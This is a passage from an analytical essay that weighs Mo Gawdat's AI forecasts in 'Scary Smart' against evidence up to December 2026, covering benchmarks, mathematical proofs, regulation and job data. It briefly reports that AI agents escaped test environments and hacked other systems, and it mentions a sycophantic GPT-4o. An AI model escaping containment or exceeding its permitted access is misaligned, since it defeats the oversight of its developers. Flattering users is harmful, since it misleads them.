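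Rifkind doubted the plan for a different reason. Gawdat had already ruled out a change of course by the few thousand people who put AI to use, from advertisers to warmongers, and Rifkind asked why it would be any easier for everybody else. Gawdat replied that it was not, but that "it is the only way."

Gawdat concedes the objection here. His plan could be the only one available and still be very unlikely to work, and it is the only one only if nobody can influence the developers. The prisoner's dilemma, which he uses to explain why developers won't stop, also applies to users. Each user would have to give up something they enjoy for an effect too small to notice, and billions of people can't negotiate a treaty as a few companies or governments might. A better answer to Rifkind, based on the arithmetic, would have been that a fairly small minority of writers could in theory make a difference,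 although a minority with worse intentions, like the people who targeted Tay, could do so too.

### Whether a smarter machine would be a kinder one

Even if people teach an AI good values, those values have to last as its intelligence grows far beyond theirs. Gawdat expects the values to improve. He writes in the extract that AI will find "the righteous answer" to many questions on its own, and that this answer will fit the intelligence of the universe, which favours abundance and life. He told Thought Economics that life makes more of both tigers and deer, rather than killing the tigers so that the deer can survive. But nature's abundance includes predators and extinctions, and a machine could favour life in general without favouring people.

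Nick Bostrom set out the main argument against this claim in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. Getting better at these things helps a machine achieve its final goal but doesn't give it a reason to change that goal. A machine could understand human ethics well enough to predict what would horrify people and still not have the goal of avoiding it.

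The thesis concerns what is possible, so it doesn't rule out that the machines people actually build will become kinder as they get smarter. Gawdat might say that learning from human writing makes this likely, though his diagram of the process includes the word "hopefully". He would need evidence to support that claim.

The claim also depends on what counts as good. Gawdat told Thought Economics that humanity has never agreed on its ethics, except that everyone wants to be happy, to make the people they care about happy, and to love and be loved. He proposes teaching AI these shared desires, but they don't settle the dilemma he raises in the extract, where a self-driving car must hit either a young girl or an old lady.

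### From users to governments

In 2021 Gawdat was dismissive of politics. He told Thought Economics that the answer was "not about regulation", and in the extract he described votes and petitions as bureaucracies that never lead to more than a count. By 2025 his position had shifted. In Gizmodo's *The World Will Enter a 15-Year AI Dystopia in 2027*, he says that people are completely able to avoid the dark period he now expects, but that he doesn't think humanity has the awareness to focus on it. This comes close to accepting Rifkind's objection. He now wants people to put pressure on governments, and governments to regulate the use of AI instead of AI itself. He argues that nobody can design a hammer that drives nails but can't kill, but the law can make it a crime to kill someone with one.

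The hammer comparison conflicts with Gawdat's own book. He had told Thought Economics that the book's main premise was that AI is not a tool, and a hammer doesn't learn anything from the person who swings it. Laws on use can deal with people who use AI for fraud or surveillance. They would do much less about a model like the flattering GPT-4o, because users were only asking it questions and the fault lay in how the developer had trained it.

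## How the predictions stand in December 2026

Gawdat's 2029 forecast has three years left and his 2049 forecast has 23, so it's too early to call either right or wrong. His other main claims have no dates, but there is already evidence on how some of them have held up. How accurate he looks depends heavily on which test one accepts, and he never proposed one.

| Claim in *Scary Smart* | What would make it true | Position in December 2026 |
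|---|---|---|
| AI will happen | Machines do work that used to need human intelligence, and people use them widely | True |
| Nobody can stop it | No government or group of companies brings about a lasting halt | True so far, though the US government has stopped particular models for a time |
| A machine will be the smartest being by 2029 | Loosely, machines beat the best people at very hard intellectual work; strictly, a machine does everything better than people | Nearly true on the loose reading, false so far on the strict one |
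| Mistakes will happen | Almost any serious accident or misuse | True, but it could hardly have been false |
| AI will be a billion times smarter by 2049 | Unknown, because the claim has no unit | Untestable as it stands |

### How early 2029 looked at the time

There was no expert consensus on 2029 when Gawdat presented it as one. In the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 738 who answered this *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* collectively gave a 50% chance by about 2060. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) put the same question to 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. Their paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported a 50% chance by 2047 and a 10% chance by 2027. Even that group would probably have put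 the chance by 2029 at not much more than 10%.

The surveys aren't strong evidence against Gawdat, though. Some of the 2023 respondents were asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, and their date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close, and the gap suggests that many researchers were more or less guessing. The date for tasks also became about 13 years earlier between two surveys held little more than a year apart, so although Gawdat was wrong about what experts believed, their views later moved a long way towards his.

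### Whether a machine is already the smartest being

The best evidence for the 2029 date comes from mathematics. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI appeared in November 2026. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

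VP ≠ VNP concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. If the rows are $a, b$ and $c, d$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. A 20-by-20 table has about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ such products. For the determinant, the minus signs allow a shortcut of a few thousand steps. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026), called the result "for now, the most important" of the year in his field.

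Some of AI's mathematical successes come from a large number of attempts. In October OpenAI posted manuscripts by an unreleased model with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems. A success rate of about 9% is remarkable in research mathematics but would be far too low for most jobs.

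The models look weaker at ordinary professional work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

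Epoch's standard is high, and many intelligent people would also fail to meet it. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. But an AI smarter than everyone on Earth should be able to meet the standard at least once.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tests models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Small error rates can add up to a drop of this size, since anyone with a 97% chance on each of five independent questions would get all five right only 86% of the time. The exam overstates how often models fail at easy things in general, because the researchers built it from questions that some model had already got wrong. Its more useful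 finding is that 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception, where extra reasoning helped far less than with text.

How close Gawdat's 2029 forecast is to coming true depends on what "smartest" means. People usually call someone the smartest in the room because of the hardest things that person can do, even if they struggle with easier ones. In that sense the forecast is close to true already, at least in mathematics, and Gawdat may have been too cautious. But he told Willy Walker that a single machine or a conglomerate of machines would do everything better than humans, and that version is plainly false today.

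If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about a thousandfold in the three years to December 2029. But they cover mostly software tasks, at a 50% success rate. The strict version of the forecast is much harder to meet, because it fails if people still do even one kind of work better than AI.

### What the critics got wrong

In 2021, two specialists disputed Gawdat's warning in Lifewire's *Artificial Intelligence Isn't Taking Over Anytime Soon, Right*. Sean O'Brien, a visiting fellow at Yale Law School's Information Society Project, called AI "woefully inadequate in many domains" and said it wasn't close to matching human intelligence. He thought the singularity was a fantasy based on misunderstandings about body and mind. Lian Jye Su, an AI analyst, said that most if not all AI still focused on a single task.

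These were reasonable descriptions of AI in 2021 but poor guides to the next five years. One general model can now write software, discuss a contract and work on a proof, so Su's remark about single tasks no longer describes the systems that most people use. Epoch's results suggest that O'Brien's complaint about inadequacy "in many domains" is still partly right, but it applies to far fewer domains than it did in 2021.

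Su's timetable has held up better. He estimated that technological singularity would be within reach after "one or two new generations of hardware and software", which hardly contradicts Gawdat. He added that a takeover would require developers to give an AI complete authority, with no checks and no kill switch. O'Brien accepted that machines could surpass people in many areas, and pointed out that pocket calculators have always been better at arithmetic. This is still the best argument against inferring superhuman intelligence from any one superhuman skill. But it is weaker when the skill is finding a proof that had escaped mathematicians for more than a century, because that takes much more of what people normally mean by intelligence than arithmetic does.

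Lifewire also reported Su's view that the real danger was deepfake videos, echo chambers and targeted political advertising that turn people against each other. Gawdat has since moved towards that view.

### Stopping AI and containing it

Gawdat's prediction that "AI will happen" has come true, since more than a billion people now use it. He also made the stronger claim that nobody can stop it, and people have made real attempts to do so.

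In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no leading developer paused, as one would expect from Gawdat's prisoner's dilemma.

Governments have more power over AI companies than letter writers do. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A government can therefore take a leading company's best products off the market. If "cannot be stopped" meant that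 no one has this power, the prediction was wrong.

But Anthropic's models were back on 1 July, 19 days later. The order covered two models from one company, and it didn't stop other developers or the research behind the next models. The restriction may have ended because it had served its purpose, rather than because competition forced the government to give way. The episode does show that stopping a model is much easier than stopping a field. A lasting halt would need several governments to act together. That would be the hardest test of Gawdat's claim, which has held so far, and nobody has tried it yet.

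Some new evidence supports Gawdat's concerns about controlling AI. In December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases in which AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. These are the kind of containment failures he warned about, but they fall well short of showing that control is impossible, since developers can learn from escapes they detect.

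### Mistakes that were bound to happen

Gawdat's prediction that mistakes will happen can't really fail, because it has no date and no minimum size. If AI had caused no harm by 2026, he could have told people to wait. The prediction was also true before he wrote it, because an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. However, the book also names particular kinds of harm, and these have turned out differently from one another.

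People are now misusing AI on a large scale. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

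There is less evidence of machines in conflict with one another. The classic example is the American stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by US regulators, describes 14 seconds in which high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell automatically, traded over 27,000 futures contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. They were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth. But the crash happened a decade before the book and involved much simpler software than today's AI. Some of the clearest recent cases are experiments, such as the simulated fishery that one distrustful agent ruined.

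AI mistakes are easy to find, but a list of them isn't enough to judge whether a technology does more harm than what it replaces. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) reports the ban and also gives the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Both fit the prediction that "mistakes will happen".

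Of the harms he predicts, Gawdat has since staked the most on job losses. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, and both findings can be true because companies can hire fewer beginners for certain work without cutting total employment. A Statistics Canada study found that hiring of young people in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). This suggests that something other than AI contributed to the decline. The evidence supports a limited effect on young workers in some occupations, but not yet mass unemployment.

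### Gawdat's own verdict and his later forecasts

Gawdat told Steven Bartlett that "Scary Smart was shockingly accurate" in The Diary of CEO's *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!* (2025). In *Broken Promises*, Gawdat (2025) recalls that he wrote the book in 2020 and that many news outlets still thought of AI as science fiction when it came out the next year. He told Bartlett that ChatGPT made everyone realise AI was real. The boom that followed bears out his claim that AI will happen, but it doesn't settle whether a machine will be the smartest being by 2029.

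Since 2021 Gawdat has made forecasts that aren't in the book, most of them bolder and with closer dates. In a 2023 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said AI would redefine the world within a few years: "we're not talking 2040. We're talking 2025, 2026." AI has changed a good deal of work and study since then, but whether it has redefined the world depends on what counts as redefining it.

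Gawdat made a much larger change in his 2025 conversation with Bartlett. He said he used to think people could alter the course of events, but now considers a short-term dystopia unavoidable. He expected signs of it in 2026 and "a clear slip" in 2027, and expected it to last 12 to 15 years in total. He calls it FACE RIPS, an acronym for the things he expects to change: freedom, accountability, human connection and equality, economics, reality, innovation and business, and power.

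He blames people for this, not machines. In a 2026 interview with Business Insider, *Former Google X exec warns the AI era will break the old rules*, he also said the biggest near-term danger is what humans tell powerful systems to do. He argued to Bartlett that lenders and arms makers profit from war, and that AI will magnify "the evil that men can do". He also expects those with the most power to feel threatened by cheap weapons, such as a $3,000 drone that can attack a warship, and to respond with surveillance and forced compliance. These are serious worries, but they don't explain why the slide should begin in 2027, or why it should last 12 years rather than 30. Because wars and surveillance already exist and he set no threshold for any of the seven changes, he could find confirmation in almost any year.

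Gawdat now says the way out of the dystopia is to hand over control completely to AI, which he says will be "our salvation". In 2021 he asked what would keep superintelligent computers from smashing people like flies, but now he fears the years before the machines take charge instead. If the dystopia lasts as long as he says, it will end between 2039 and 2042, well before 2049, the year by which he predicted AI would be a billion times smarter than humans.

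His forecasts about work are easier to check. Bartlett suggested that AI would create new jobs as well as destroy old ones, just as cheaper coal had led people to use more of it. Gawdat called the idea "100% crap", as Burleigh (2025) reported in Fortune in *AI is gutting workforces*. His evidence was his own start-up, Emma Love, which he runs with two engineers and a lot of AIs and which he says would once have needed 350 developers. Bartlett gave his girlfriend's breathwork retreats as an example of work that people would still want humans to do. Gawdat agreed, but asked who would pay for them once the accountants had lost their salaries. That's a good question, but in asking it he assumed the mass job losses he was supposed to be demonstrating. The example of one small company also doesn't show what happens to total employment when software becomes much cheaper to write.

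A year later, the blurb for Gawdat's June 2026 appearance on The Diary Of A CEO put a number on the claim, saying that 30% of jobs will disappear by 2027. Gawdat makes a narrower claim in the episode itself. The blurb's version is very unlikely to come true. In the spring of 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy, the United States lost about 14% of its jobs in two months. A 30% loss would be about twice as large, and neither the American nor the Canadian study found anything close to the start of one.

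Other people have made similar forecasts and missed. In an interview with Newton, *Google's James Manyika is betting that doomers are wrong about AI and jobs*, the senior Google executive recalled predictions that half of all jobs would be gone within two years. "Well, two years is up," he said, and he offered to bet against anyone who makes the same prediction for the next two. Google sells AI, so Manyika has a reason to play down the danger to jobs, but he is willing to lose money if he's wrong.

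Gawdat has also moved up his date for AGI, first to 2027, and in the June 2026 episode he said it had already arrived. Nobody can prove him wrong because there is no agreed test for AGI, but models that fail all of Epoch's tasks when held to the standard for its staff don't fit the usual definition well.

Gawdat's next book, *Alive*, might settle whether he still stands by 2049, but it isn't out yet. The Portobello Bookshop in Edinburgh originally listed it for 15 October 2026. The Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln now lists the hardback for 25 February 2027, and Booktopia in Australia lists the ebook for 2 March. Gawdat wrote the book with "Trixie", an AI character he put together from several language models. It moves from the history of AI through the hard times ahead to a future utopia.

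A draft chapter that Gawdat posted in 2025 still relies on acceleration. He divides computing into an era that lasted many decades, an era of learning machines that lasted just over 20 years, and an era of "augmented intelligence" that was ending after a little over two years. This pattern depends a lot on where he sets the boundaries between eras. If each era were a tenth as long as the one before, the next would have lasted about ten weeks and the whole series would have ended during 2025.

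The descriptions of the finished book, *Alive*, are vaguer about timing and more hopeful than Gawdat was with Bartlett. Akademibokhandeln's blurb reads, "The rise of superintelligence is inevitable. A dystopian future is not." Neither that blurb nor Booktopia's outline mentions 2049 or a factor of a billion.
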